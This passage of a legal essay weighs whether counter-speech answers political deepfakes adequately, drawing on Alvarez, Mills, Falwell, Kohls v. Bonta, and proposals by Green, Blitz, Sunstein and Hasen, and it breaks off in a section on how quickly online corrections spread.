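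The premise also weakens the challengers' case in one respect, because anyone who insists on the old rule must also accept Brandeis's exception for emergencies.

### Why satirists want realism

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute opened its Minnesota brief by asking the judge to imagine a *Saturday Night Live* sketch, with actors in makeup and a convincing copy of a news channel's graphics. Minnesota's ban does not cover that sketch because it excludes fakes that depend on a human impersonator's skill. A comedian could be committing a crime by making the same sketch with an AI voice. Human impersonations can mislead people too. The fact-checking site Snopes published an article on whether Sarah Palin had said "I can see Russia from my house", a line from a *Saturday Night Live* sketch.

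Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, relied on *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). *Hustler* had parodied a real Campari advertising series with a fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The Supreme Court protected the magazine, observing that American political debate would have been "considerably poorer" without satirical cartoons. The joke depended on looking like a real Campari advertisement, just as Kohls's video depended on Harris's voice and her campaign's style.

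Some readers will always mistake satire for fact. Donald Trump once shared a Babylon Bee article about Twitter shutting down its network to protect Joe Biden, apparently believing it. *USA Today* consulted fifteen sources before concluding that a Bee story about a court overturning Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death was satire. If fooling one reader were enough to make a work deceptive, satirists would have to write for the most credulous person in the audience.

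Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, objected that "most people will believe" the Harris video "to be real" because it repeated themes people already associated with her. If he was right, *Falwell* offers little help, because the jury in that case had found that nobody could reasonably take the parody as a statement of fact.

Requiring labels may not solve the problem. Kohls already puts the word "parody" on most of his videos, but Kosseff told Belanger, a reporter for Ars Technica, that compelled labels change the character of a parody. A satirist who chooses a title keeps control of the joke, which is harder when the state dictates the wording and type size.

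The satire argument is strong against laws that treat resemblance as proof of deceit. But a satirist wants the audience to recognise the target and to realise, sooner or later, that the target never said the words, whereas someone who forges a bribery confession needs the audience never to find out. Protecting satirists is a reason to draft a law carefully, but it gives forgers no independent claim to protection.

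### Answers that burden less speech

Kennedy had an example of successful counter-speech in *Alvarez*. People thought Alvarez was a phony even before the FBI began investigating him. Once his lie became public, people mocked him online, newspapers reported it, and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

Kennedy also suggested that the government publish an online database of medal winners so that anyone could check a claim. The government replied that it had studied the idea in 2008 and found it impracticable, which Kennedy doubted because a searchable private database already existed. He was also unpersuaded by the argument that lost military records made some claims impossible to check, because without records a prosecutor would struggle to prove the lie too.

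Supporters of the recent rulings think similar tools are available for deepfakes. Calvert listed those that Judge Park considered viable in Hawaii, including crowd-sourced fact-checking, factual statements from the state and a database of deceptive content. Lyons favoured private methods such as X's Community Notes. Users write and rate notes on posts, and a note appears once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute proposed that Minnesota assign staff to reply to videos with messages such as "this media is AI-generated".

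California's newspaper publishers made a similar argument against the state's first deepfake law in 2019. According to the law review note *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, they reminded legislators that *The Washington Post* and others had debunked an altered video that made Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. In 2024, fact-checkers examined Kohls's Harris video, and *Newsweek* reported the Harris campaign's response within two days.

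The comparison with the medal database is weaker than it looks. The military had awarded the Medal of Honor 3,476 times, so it was possible to list every recipient and catch anyone who falsely claimed the medal. A database of deepfakes can contain only the fakes that somebody has already identified, so a voter who doesn't find this morning's recording in it still doesn't know whether the recording is real. Kennedy's point about lost records is also weaker when time is short. An expert may need three weeks to prove that the bribery recording is fake, which is soon enough for a prosecutor but too late for someone voting tomorrow.

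The Supreme Court considered the lack of time to reply in an earlier case about a newspaper editorial. On November 6, 1962, Birmingham, Alabama, voted on whether to replace its city commission with a mayor and council. That day the *Birmingham Post-Herald* published an editorial urging the change, and the state prosecuted its editor, James Mills, under a law against electioneering on election day. Alabama's highest court upheld the law because it protected voters from last-minute charges that nobody could answer or check before the polls closed. Supporters of deepfake laws also fear claims that come too late to answer. Stephenson asked Minnesota's legislators to imagine fake images mailed to voters a week before an election.

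In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), Justice Hugo Black doubted that Alabama's argument was relevant and found "a fatal flaw" in it. The law let people make accusations until the last minute of the day before the election, then made it a crime to answer them on election day, "the only time they can be effectively answered". Justice William O. Douglas wrote in a concurrence that, according to press associations, editorial comment on election day had disappeared from Alabama since the 1962 vote.

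*Mills* is good authority against a blackout that silences both accusers and defenders. A ban confined to forged recordings would leave the candidate free to deny them and newspapers free to report the denial, so Black's objection would not apply. The decision is more useful as a warning about broad or vague laws. If such laws make cautious newspapers and campaigns go quiet in the final hours, they silence the people best placed to correct a fake.

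*281 Care Committee* comes closer to the problem. Minnesota's county attorneys argued that counter-speech was less effective than the law they were defending, especially towards the end of a campaign. The Eighth Circuit rejected that argument and called counter-speech the "tried-and-true buffer and elixir" for political speech, in a passage the challengers often quote. But the county attorneys had offered common sense rather than data, and the case concerned written claims about school funding.

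### Whether it works and whether it is safer

Kennedy's opinion combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that counter-speech works, or, as he wrote, that refutation "can overcome the lie". The second is that a government that can punish falsehood is more dangerous than the falsehoods, which is why he invoked the Ministry of Truth from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Loewenstein (2024), in a *Fordham Law Review* article on political deepfakes, lists counter-speech and distrust in government as separate rationales for the First Amendment.

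Evidence about corrections bears only on the claim that counter-speech works. If 300,000 of the 400,000 people who hear the bribery recording vote without hearing the denial or without believing it, counter-speech has failed. Someone who distrusts the government can still argue that a state able to suppress the recording could also suppress Dawn O'Brien's pictures of Governor Green, and that officials would do more harm than forgers over many elections. Monforton and Schulman took roughly this position when they wrote that "we must live with 'misinformation'" for the sake of free elections.

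That is also a prediction, but the evidence for it comes from how officials and candidates use such laws. The Driehaus complaint, the silent editorial pages in Alabama and the months-long investigation of Dan Bartel's mailers all support it. But Stewart and Littau found no sign that any state had enforced a political deepfake law, writing before anyone had challenged one in court. Unenforced laws may still deter speakers, but that harm is harder to measure.

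The two claims also bear on different parts of a court's analysis. The challengers' argument that counter-speech is a less restrictive alternative depends on counter-speech working. Distrust of government better explains why courts presume that content-based laws are invalid and are even harsher on viewpoint-based ones. Strong evidence that corrections fail would weaken the challengers' tailoring argument but would not affect that presumption.

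If defenders of this view applied their distrust of government as a judge of truth everywhere, they would also have to reject defamation and fraud cases, which require a public body to decide what is true. Few of them go that far. Volokh has moved between the two sides of the argument about lies in general. In *Alvarez*, the plurality cited one of his briefs alongside the government's contention that false statements lack protection. By 2024, he thought some lies should be "categorically immune from liability", as quoted by Monforton and Schulman, who place lies about election campaigns and government officials in that category. He saw fewer problems with narrow laws on lies about election procedures. Kosseff likewise told Belanger that states might be able to regulate deepfakes about the mechanics of voting.

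Officials' self-interest explains this exception better than the difficulty of finding the truth does. Whether a candidate spoke the words on a recording has a definite answer, just as whether polls close at noon does. But officials have more to gain from controlling what people hear about candidates than what they hear about polling hours. Monforton and Schulman found an example of this self-interest in the committee debate on Montana's bill, where a legislator spoke of members' need to defend their honor.

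## The view that counter-speech fails against realistic fakes

Most defenders of deepfake laws accept that true speech should answer ordinary political lies. They think a convincing forged recording is different because it can appear too late to answer, people treat recordings as proof, and the forger speaks in the candidate's own voice. If they are right, a state can restrict such forgeries without rejecting the counter-speech doctrine, because the conditions that let counter-speech work are missing.

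Supporters of this view disagree about how far the law should go. In *Counterfeit Campaign Speech* (2019), election law scholar Rebecca Green proposed a criminal ban. It would punish anyone who knowingly makes fake material of a candidate with intent to deceive voters and distort the election, unless the material is clearly identified as fake. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen prefers mandatory labels. In the Los Angeles Times article *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), he called them the least restrictive remedy.

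In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron gave an influential early warning that fakes were becoming more realistic and harder to detect, and that even unsophisticated people could make them. In a passage Green quotes, they conceded that the First Amendment seems to rule out a "sweeping ban" but thought it left room for narrower ones. The law professor Marc Blitz went further in *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods* (2020), arguing that using a deepfake to deceive people is largely outside the First Amendment's scope.

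### When there is no time to answer

A correction that arrives after people have voted cannot change their ballots. A state can therefore argue that a fake released just before the vote falls within Brandeis's exception for emergencies. The California Attorney General's *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) gives the example of the fake Biden robocalls, which reached thousands of voters shortly before the New Hampshire primary.

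Green added that candidates cannot deny a fake until they know about it. That may take a while when the forger uses phone calls or text messages, which reporters may never come across. In 2018 a volunteer used a texting platform to send a fake message that seemed to come from Beto O'Rourke's Senate campaign in Texas. O'Rourke's denials repaired some of the damage, partly because the message was too outrageous to be convincing.

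This argument depends on what it takes to expose a falsehood. If a denial is enough, there is time to answer almost any fake except one released in the final hours. If exposing a fake takes three weeks of forensic work, any fake released in the last three weeks of the campaign comes too late to answer.

The shortage of time to respond also justifies only a short ban. California presented its 120-day limit as evidence of narrow tailoring, although most of that period leaves time for an answer. Green would limit her ban to a set period too. She pointed to federal campaign finance rules that apply for 30 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, then suggested that deepfakes might need a longer period because they are so hard to detect. That is a fair reason, but each extra week makes it harder to call the situation an emergency. Where many people vote early, counting back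 from the start of voting, as Montana does, makes more sense than counting back from election day.

California also cited *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), in which a plurality of the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld limits on campaign speech near polling places. Under that ruling, a state can sometimes restrict political speech to protect people as they vote. But campaigners could still say whatever they liked away from the polls, whereas a deepfake ban applies everywhere.

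### When the lie looks like proof

Weissman told the Los Angeles Times that counter-speech is inadequate because a deepfake shows candidates "saying or doing something that in fact they didn't". He thought it was much harder to persuade people that an apparent event never happened than to answer an opponent's accusation.

Blitz explained the difference with a variation on *Alvarez*. Suppose Xavier Alvarez had backed his claim to the Medal of Honor with a fake video of Ronald Reagan placing it around his neck, and had inserted the clip among genuine footage of other award ceremonies. Anyone who looked for evidence might come across the forgery. Green made a similar point, comparing a deepfake to Alvarez adding his own name to the database of medal winners that Kennedy had proposed. Counter-speech worked against the real Alvarez because people could check his claim against records he did not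 control.

Blitz calls these fakes "non-testimonial falsehoods". People who hear a lie know they are relying on the speaker's word and can ask whether the speaker is trustworthy, but people who see planted evidence think they have observed the event for themselves. *Lies, Line Drawing, and (Deep) Fake News* (Blitz, 2018) suggests, in a passage that Green quotes, that a state might restrict altered video without restricting a speaker who gives a convincing but false account of his own memories.

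Blitz argues that freedom of speech gives people control over their own statements and art, even false ones, but not over every source that others use to check what they say. Someone may share a *Wall Street Journal* article but has no right to produce a fake edition and pass it off as real. Federal law already bans making military medals without permission, and he reads all the justices in *Alvarez* as accepting that the government could ban a fake register of medal winners.

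Judges also give recordings special weight. Green cites *Scott v. Harris* (2007), in which the Supreme Court relied on a police car's video of a chase and disregarded the plaintiff's conflicting testimony. In 2012 a federal appeals court referred to the "self-authenticating character" of audio and video recordings. If judges prefer a video to a person's own account, it is hard to blame voters for doing the same.

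A denial may do little to change a voter's mind. Suppose a voter hears the bribery recording and thinks it 80% likely to be genuine. The voter assumes that every innocent candidate would deny it and that 95% of guilty ones would too. After hearing the denial, the voter should still think the recording about 79% likely to be genuine.

Independent evidence can reduce a voter's belief in a recording much more than a bare denial can. Suppose the candidate can show that they were on live television during the supposed conversation, and the voter expects such proof to exist for half of all fakes but only 1% of genuine recordings. The voter's 80% confidence that the recording is genuine should then fall to about 7%. The counterfeit-evidence argument is therefore strong against bare denials but much weaker against answers that come with proof.

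Richard Hasen, another election law scholar, identified a dilemma for laws against campaign lies. If people can easily verify that a statement is false, they can answer it without a law. Green replied that a ban is meant for fakes that voters cannot check. But a prosecutor would also have to prove that the recording was fake, so a ban is most useful against forgeries that experts can expose eventually but not before the vote. If nobody can ever tell whether a recording is genuine, a prosecution will probably fail, or it may punish someone for publishing the truth.

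The argument also depends on people continuing to trust recordings. If voters learn to suspect every clip, a forged confession carries no more weight than any other claim, and there is less reason to treat it differently. Blitz expects audiences to grow more sceptical but doesn't think courts should simply accept this. He draws on Fourth Amendment cases in which judges adjusted the rules on searches to stop new technology from reducing people's privacy too much. Judges could likewise protect people's ability to rely on recordings now that forging them is easy.

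### When the forger borrows a voice

Green describes a fake of a candidate as identity theft. A liar who says that a candidate supports a new tax gives voters the liar's own account of the candidate's views, whereas a forger gives them what seems to be the candidate's account. States already punish some impersonation, and can do so without deciding which political opinions are true. Green concludes that they may also punish people who forge a candidate's words.

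She relies partly on *United States v. Chappell* (2012), in which a federal appeals court upheld Virginia's law against impersonating police officers. The defendant, a former employee of a sheriff's office in the state, had falsely claimed to be an officer to avoid a speeding ticket. In 2017 a Texas appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge from a man accused of setting up Facebook profiles in his ex-wife's name, using nude photographs of her. The court treated impersonation as a kind of conduct.

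This reasoning applies to flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. Green imagines a supporter faking a speech in which a candidate with a history of racist remarks praises the contributions of minorities. A voter might then choose the candidate because of views the candidate does not hold.

The comparison with impersonation is imperfect, though. The man in *Chappell* claimed to be an officer, whereas someone who posts the bribery recording claims only to have a recording of the candidate. Green noticed a similar gap in federal election law, which forbids candidates and their agents from falsely presenting themselves as acting for an opponent and so may not cover deepfakes. Forgery is a closer comparison, since a person who forges a cheque pretends that someone else signed it.

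Impersonation laws also tend to require more than a false identity. The Texas law required an intent to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten. A deepfake law would need a similar limit, and Green tries to supply one by requiring an intent to deceive voters and distort the election.

The California Attorney General preferred to compare fakes of candidates with defamation, and fakes that undermine confidence in results with fraud. Green doubts that existing defamation law is enough. It is a poor fit because the false words seem to come from the victim, and damage to reputation is harder to prove when some voters may like the candidate better for those words. Candidates may also be unable to identify the forger, and a lawsuit can take months or years. These are good reasons for a more specific law, but they don't show that a court would act before the vote.

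### Hard cases

In 1972 Donald Segretti, who was working to re-elect President Nixon, sent out a letter on "Citizens for Muskie" stationery. It made Edmund Muskie, a Democratic candidate for president, appear to accuse two rivals of sexual misconduct. Segretti was convicted under a law on anonymous campaign literature, which fit awkwardly because the letter carried someone else's name. The letterhead was false evidence of who had written the letter, and the deception required no digital tools.

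Mendez held that the old principles still apply to new technology, and Segretti's letter lets a state reply that punishing forgery is one of them. But a law that covers AI recordings and not forged letters would then need some other justification. Segretti also testified that he did not want anyone to believe the letter and only meant to create confusion among the candidates. If a jury accepted that, he might escape a law like Green's.

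A skilled impressionist could record the bribery confession and post it as a secret recording, and voters would have as much reason to believe it as if AI had produced the voice. Minnesota's ban would not cover that recording, although every argument for the ban applies to it.

The state's best answer is that AI makes such forgeries quick and cheap to produce. The California Attorney General cited a professor who made a deepfake of himself in eight minutes for $11. The Supreme Court has also allowed legislatures to address the most pressing part of a problem first.

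Misleadingly edited clips are harder to classify. Green imagines a candidate who says, "I don't believe we should get rid of all immigrants!" An opponent cuts the opening words, so the candidate seems to call for getting rid of all immigrants. Green would exempt such a clip from her ban because reporters can find and broadcast the full speech.

Yet Green's rule would cover the Pelosi video, which someone made by slowing down genuine footage and which newspapers were able to debunk. The rule seems to depend on whether the editor altered the sound or merely cut it, but her justification depends on whether voters can check the original. If nobody else has the full recording, voters can't check a clip that was merely cut, so her justification would apply to it even though her rule seems not to. Green considered making editors publish the unedited version in such cases, decided that this would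 be unworkable, and suggested that courts might look at the editor's intent.

Satire can also lose its context. Elon Musk shared Kohls's Harris video without mentioning that it was a parody. California argued that people who saw only his post might think the video was real, and that a label inside the video would have stayed with it when Musk shared it. The parody would mislead those viewers much as a deliberate forgery would.

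Kohls's position is different if he meant people to get the joke. In *Golb v. Attorney General of New York* (2017), a federal appeals court explained that a parody can succeed even if some people miss the joke, but an author who means to fool everyone has produced a hoax. Someone who knowingly removes the context to deceive voters is closer to a forger than Kohls is. But Green's draft punishes the person who made the fake, so it might not cover someone who only reposted it.

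### Whether forged recordings are different in kind

The challengers reply that written lies also spread quickly, can appear the night before an election and are often believed even after they are corrected. Yet courts have struck down broad laws against false campaign statements, including Minnesota's and Ohio's. A state therefore cannot justify a deepfake law merely by showing that some voters will miss the correction or refuse to believe it, because the same reasoning would justify a ban on false leaflets.

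Defenders of the laws have not offered evidence that answers this reply. The California Attorney General told Mendez that the "very nature" of deepfakes makes them difficult to undo with more speech, but cited studies of claims about voter fraud. In one study, fact-checks did not measurably repair the damage such claims had done to people's confidence in elections.

Green relied on an experiment by the political scientist John Bullock, whose subjects continued to think less of a candidate even after learning that the researchers had invented the candidate's positions. These findings suggest that corrections often fail, but not that they fail more often against recordings. Franks and Waldman (2019) made a broader complaint, blaming unlimited free speech rights for "the reign of unanswerable speech" in the digital age.

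To show that deepfakes differ in kind, a state would have to compare them with the same lie in another form. Researchers could play the bribery recording to 1,000 people, give another 1,000 a written report of the same confession, and then show both groups the same denial. Suppose that 300 readers believe the report before the denial and 150 after it, while 700 listeners believe the recording before the denial and 350 after it. Half the believers in each group change their minds, so the denial is equally effective by that measure. But the recording leaves 200 more people deceived, and a state trying to protect an election could reasonably care more about that difference. If only 160 listeners still believed the recording after the denial, the state would have little reason to treat it differently from the report.

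The test would also have to include stronger answers than a denial, such as an independent fact-check, and a realistic delay before people see them. Because a fake can change what people believe without changing their votes, the state would also need some evidence that it affects how people vote or whether they vote. The law could then cover only what the evidence supports. If the difference appeared only for audio released in the final week, it would not justify a four-month ban that also covered edited photographs.

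Under Blitz's argument, the state would have less to prove. He thinks courts should apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on fabricated evidence. That standard generally requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit, but not the least restrictive alternative. A judge could then uphold a viewpoint-neutral law even if counter-speech would work fairly well. This would depart significantly from the strict scrutiny that Mendez and Park applied.

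It would also require judges to separate video used as evidence from video used as expression, and Blitz admits that many videos are both. Even security camera footage can become part of a political film. Partly for that reason, he expects disclosure rules to have the best chance of surviving in court, along with measures that protect ways of authenticating recordings. His argument therefore gives limited support to a ban like Minnesota's, which applies even to labeled deepfakes.

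## The view that each law should be weighed by harm and fit

Marc Blitz would relax strict scrutiny only for fabricated evidence. Other scholars would take a similar approach to laws against many kinds of falsehood. They think counter-speech is often but not always enough to protect voters, so a judge should weigh the harm a law prevents against the speech it restricts. Under that test, a narrow law against forged confessions in the last days of a campaign might survive, even though AB 2839 did not.

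### Justice Breyer's test

The main legal support for this view is Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion in *Alvarez*. He agreed with Kennedy's plurality that the Stolen Valor Act was unconstitutional, but he used a more flexible test. He asked how seriously the law would harm speech, how important its purpose was, how well it would serve that purpose and whether a less restrictive law could achieve it. Breyer called this intermediate scrutiny, or "proportionality", and meant it for laws that deserve neither "near-automatic condemnation" nor "near-automatic approval".

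Breyer thought lies could have value. A lie can protect someone's privacy or calm a panic, and the fear of prosecution can silence people who have something true to say. But he thought a law posed less danger to valuable speech when it covered false claims about easily verifiable facts, such as who holds a medal. For laws on false claims about subjects like religion, history or the social sciences, he accepted that strict scrutiny was often right.

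Breyer then went through the laws that already punish falsehood and found that nearly all have built-in limits. A fraud victim must have relied on the lie and lost something because of it. Defamation requires a statement that damages someone's reputation. Perjury law covers only testimony under oath, where a lie can corrupt a legal proceeding. Trademark law usually requires that customers are likely to be confused. Breyer wrote that such limits ensure the threat of punishment does not "roam at large" where a lie does little harm.

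The Stolen Valor Act had no such limits. Breyer suggested that Congress could require proof of specific harm, or have the law apply only in settings where the lie was most likely to do damage. In 2013 Congress passed a new version that covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

Breyer warned that this kind of narrowing would be harder in politics. A campaign lie is more likely to change what people do, because it may change their votes. But prosecuting it is also more dangerous, because the prosecution may change the election result and prosecutors may choose their targets for political reasons. He concluded that a law on political lies might have to be especially narrow, but he did not rule one out.

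Most of the deepfake laws that judges have examined would have trouble passing this test too. Hawaii punished people for recklessly ignoring a risk, even if no one was harmed or even deceived. Maryland requires actual or intended harm, which is closer to what Breyer wanted.

### Why an opinion joined by one other justice matters

Only one other U.S. Supreme Court justice, Elena Kagan, joined Breyer's opinion, but *The Right to Lie* (Dorf on Law, 2012) points out that there was no majority against the Act without their two votes. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no opinion has a majority, lower courts generally follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result. A state can argue that Breyer's reasoning is the narrowest because it would strike down fewer laws than Kennedy's. It can add that the three dissenters would have upheld even the Stolen Valor Act, so five of the nine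 justices did not apply strict scrutiny to Alvarez's lie.

That argument has not helped states defend laws on campaign speech. In *281 Care Committee*, the Eighth Circuit held that *Alvarez* did not control the case because the lie in *Alvarez* was not political speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez applied strict scrutiny to California's AB 2839. He cited Breyer's opinion against the state to show that fraud requires reliance and actual injury, neither of which AB 2839 required.

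A state defending a deepfake law would also have to show that a forged recording is more like a lie about receiving a medal than a false claim about history or religion. Whether the candidate spoke the words is a question of fact, like whether someone received a medal. But the comparison is weaker when an expert needs three weeks to establish that fact, since it is then not "easily" verifiable, and also because the recording concerns an election.

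The Supreme Court may eventually choose a test itself. Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer have all left since 2012, and Daxton Stewart has called the precedent "precarious", according to First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*

### Sunstein's presumption and his four factors

In *Falsehoods and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) proposed a presumption in favour of protecting false statements. The government could overcome it by showing that a falsehood will cause serious harm and that no measure more protective of speech would avoid that harm. This test resembles strict scrutiny, but Sunstein is much more willing to believe that a state could meet it.

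One of Sunstein's reasons is a tension between *Alvarez* and *New York Times v. Sullivan*. *Sullivan* lets politicians sue over defamatory lies that they could usually answer in public, whereas the reasoning in *Alvarez* seems to require them to rely on counter-speech instead. Sunstein sees two ways to reconcile the decisions. Courts may allow libel suits simply because they are traditional, in which case the tradition does not support a new law on deepfakes. Or courts may allow them because counter-speech does not repair a damaged reputation well enough, in which case a state can make the same argument about a forged confession.

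Sunstein would let government regulate a deepfake only if it threatens serious embarrassment or damage to someone's reputation, and the fakery is neither reasonably obvious nor prominently disclosed. He would apply the same rule to crudely edited videos, whether or not the forger used AI.

Sunstein's rule requires harm, so a law built on it would cover fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that help one. Mendez objected to this imbalance in AB 2839, and Sunstein does not resolve it. Many laws that follow Breyer's advice to require injury would have the same problem. Defamation law is also one-sided, but it has a long history. A legislature could define the harm as deceiving voters, which would include flattering fakes, but that harm is harder to prove than damage to one person's reputation.

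Sunstein (2022), in *Does the First Amendment Protect Falsehoods?*, later set out four factors for judging falsehoods in general, each with four levels:

- The speaker may be lying, reckless, negligent or reasonably mistaken.
- The harm may be grave, moderate, minor or nonexistent.
- It may be certain, probable, improbable or highly improbable.
- It may come immediately, in the near future, reasonably soon or in the distant future.

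The case for constitutional protection grows stronger as a falsehood moves down these scales.

### The bribery recording and a parody

The invented bribery recording scores near the top on every factor. The forger is lying. The harm is grave if the recording changes who becomes governor, and any harm will come within 36 hours. How likely the harm is remains less certain, because some listeners will doubt the recording and others will vote as they had planned. If 300,000 people still believe the recording when they vote, and 5% of them switch from the candidate to the opponent, 15,000 votes change sides. The candidate would then lose a race they would otherwise have won by fewer than 30,000 votes.

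Suppose that on the same Monday a satirist posts a video in which the candidate's cloned voice sings about taking bribes, with the word "parody" on screen throughout. The two cases are equally urgent, but they differ in the speaker's state of mind and the likelihood of harm. The satirist knows that the candidate never sang the words but expects viewers to know it too, which is not lying in any ordinary sense. Viewers who get the joke may still turn against the candidate, but then criticism has persuaded them, and a state should not prevent that.

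Some viewers will miss the label. If 5% of an audience of 400,000 do, the parody deceives 20,000 people, and a judge who only added up harms might call that serious in a close race. Under Sunstein's disclosure condition, however, a prominently labeled fake stays protected even if a few people believe it, so the satirist is safer under his rule than under the four factors alone. Someone else who cuts off the label and reposts the video as real would have a different state of mind and would lose that protection.

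The factors are less helpful when they conflict. A forger who posts the bribery recording in June has a worse state of mind than a careless voter who believes it and shares it the night before the election, but the voter's post does its harm sooner and leaves less time for an answer. Sunstein's scales show that each case is worse in one respect, but not which speaker has the stronger claim to protection.

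Sunstein would not necessarily punish either of them. In *A Framework for Regulating Falsehoods* (2022), he pointed out that government can require labels or warnings instead. His tone was more urgent in *Deepfakes* (2025), where he called for "strong steps" against deepfakes that manipulate people in ways that cause political harm.

### Hasen's case for labelling

Richard Hasen also thinks counter-speech sometimes fails, but he distrusts bans more than Sunstein does. In his book *Cheap Speech* (2022), he compares political information to the market for used cars. If buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, or "lemon", they will not pay full price for any car, and owners of good cars stop selling. Hasen thinks voters who cannot tell reliable news from fabrication similarly discount all news, which makes good journalism less profitable.

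Deepfakes make this worse because voters may believe a forgery and politicians can dismiss a real recording as fake, an advantage that Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend. Hasen gives the example of Donald Trump, who apologised for the *Access Hollywood* tape in 2016 and claimed a year later that it was not authentic.

Hasen prefers a label to a ban because a ban would not help voters recognise genuine recordings. In a passage of his book quoted in *Who Pays for Cheap Speech?* (Franks, 2022), he proposes requiring large platforms to use the "best reasonably available technology" to mark altered audio and video of candidates and elected officials as altered. He called this "more narrowly tailored" than punishing or removing deepfakes. Hasen had already defended such a law in *Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices* (2020), arguing that it serves a compelling interest in voters' access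 to truthful political information.

Hasen's rule would apply to both the bribery recording and the parody. It would not require anyone to decide whether either one harmed the candidate, so it avoids the one-sidedness Mendez objected to. It would still single out speech about politicians, and Hasen acknowledged in a talk recorded by UVA Law (2022) that courts might reject the label as compelled speech.

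Hasen would ban only verifiably false statements about when, where and how to vote, such as a claim that people can vote by text message. He would not ban a claim that an election was "rigged", because the word has many meanings and an official would have to choose one. He asks people to imagine the president they hate most appointing a "speech czar" to decide what is misleading. The bribery recording does not misstate any voting rule, so under his proposals it would stay online with a label.

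### Objections from both sides

People who think more speech remains the remedy object that weighing each law gives judges and officials discretion the doctrine was meant to deny them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies* treats *Alvarez* as an example of protecting speech out of distrust of government. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected as "startling and dangerous" the idea that First Amendment protection should depend on a case-by-case comparison of social costs and benefits.

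Breyer's choice of test drew criticism too. An ABA Journal article found it puzzling because courts ordinarily apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Alvarez, Part II.F* argues that intermediate scrutiny would protect too little speech. A law making publishers pay for every defamatory error, however careful they had been, would protect reputations better than *Sullivan* does, so it could pass the usual form of the test even though it would deter newspapers from publishing true stories. Breyer's version is more demanding because he also weighed the damage to speech, but that weighing brings back the judge's discretion.

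Sunstein's answer is to require an independent tribunal and a high standard of proof. He also suggests modest fines and a right to a correction, and he would have an independent agency, not a politician, enforce any general law on campaign lies. Another essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that the danger depends on the institution, since a body created to look for falsehoods has an incentive to find some.

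These safeguards would reduce abuse but take time. Ohio had a separate elections commission enforce its law on false campaign statements, and a preliminary finding still hurt the Susan B. Anthony List before a final decision. If an agency waits for strong proof, it will probably rule on the bribery recording after the vote.

People who think counter-speech fails object mainly to that delay. Under a law that requires proven injury, a court cannot act until the injury has happened. *Destined to Deceive*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes a foreseeable-harm standard for the creators and publishers of political deepfakes, which would let a court act sooner. But the court would still have to predict harm, and Mendez rejected California's "reasonably likely to harm" standard partly because it was speculative.

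Labels may also let an effective fake through. Franks agrees that Hasen's proposal is narrower than a ban but thinks it is also less effective, partly because some people share disinformation to humiliate its target and don't care whether it is accurate. Sunstein's account of deepfakes raises a similar doubt about his own rule, which protects any fake with a prominent disclosure. He thinks part of a viewer's mind may remain convinced by a video even after the viewer learns it is fake. Hasen (2022) conceded in *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us* that his remedies might be inadequate.

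### What the three views disagree about

The two sides disagree partly about how quickly corrections appear and how many of the people who saw the fake also see them. Defenders of the counter-speech doctrine point to the Harris video, which fact-checkers examined within days. Their opponents worry more about fakes sent privately or released just before the vote. Anyone who weighs each law separately needs to know how the speed and reach of corrections vary with when the fake is released and how it is distributed.

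They also disagree about how a correction affects the people it reaches. If most of those people stop believing a forged recording, a state has little reason to ban one released in June, but having months to reply helps much less if many still judge the candidate by it.

The evidence may not settle either point, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. Mendez ruled against California when the experts disagreed. Sunstein would also put the burden on the government, which would have to show serious harm that a measure more protective of speech could not avoid. But he is more willing than Mendez to conclude that counter-speech cannot undo the damage from a deepfake.

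Finally, they disagree about whether a legislature can write a law that covers the bribery recording but not the parody. Breyer thought narrowing was possible but difficult in politics. If he was right, a court could strike down AB 2839 and still uphold a law limited to convincing, undisclosed forgeries that someone knowingly passes off as real. But if nobody can draft such a law clearly enough for satirists to know what it forbids, even a judge who expects corrections to fail has a reason to reject it.

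## How quickly and how widely online corrections travel

X publishes every Community Note with its ratings and status history, so researchers know a good deal about how fast corrections appear there. Courts have cited Community Notes and Grok, X's AI chatbot, as ways to answer deepfakes. Most of the data cover misleading posts of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen to a forged recording of a candidate.

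### How fast a post gathers its audience

*The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) used newly released view counts from Twitter, now X, to track tweets from the moment of posting. On average, new views peaked after 72 seconds. The median tweet had half its views after about 80 minutes, and about 95% of tweets were getting almost no new views after a day.

Misleading posts that people fact-check seem to last longer. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, tracked reposts minute by minute for 237,677 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024, each of which had a user-proposed note. The average post took about six hours to collect half the reposts it would get in its first 36 hours. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) found similar timing, with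 half of all retweets coming in the first 5 hours and 80% within 16.

The 80-minute and six-hour figures may differ partly because the first measures views and the second measures reposts. The 80-minute figure also describes ordinary tweets, while posts that attract notes tend to be more popular. Six hours is probably the better guess for a viral fake, although it doesn't measure how many people saw the post.

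### How long a note takes

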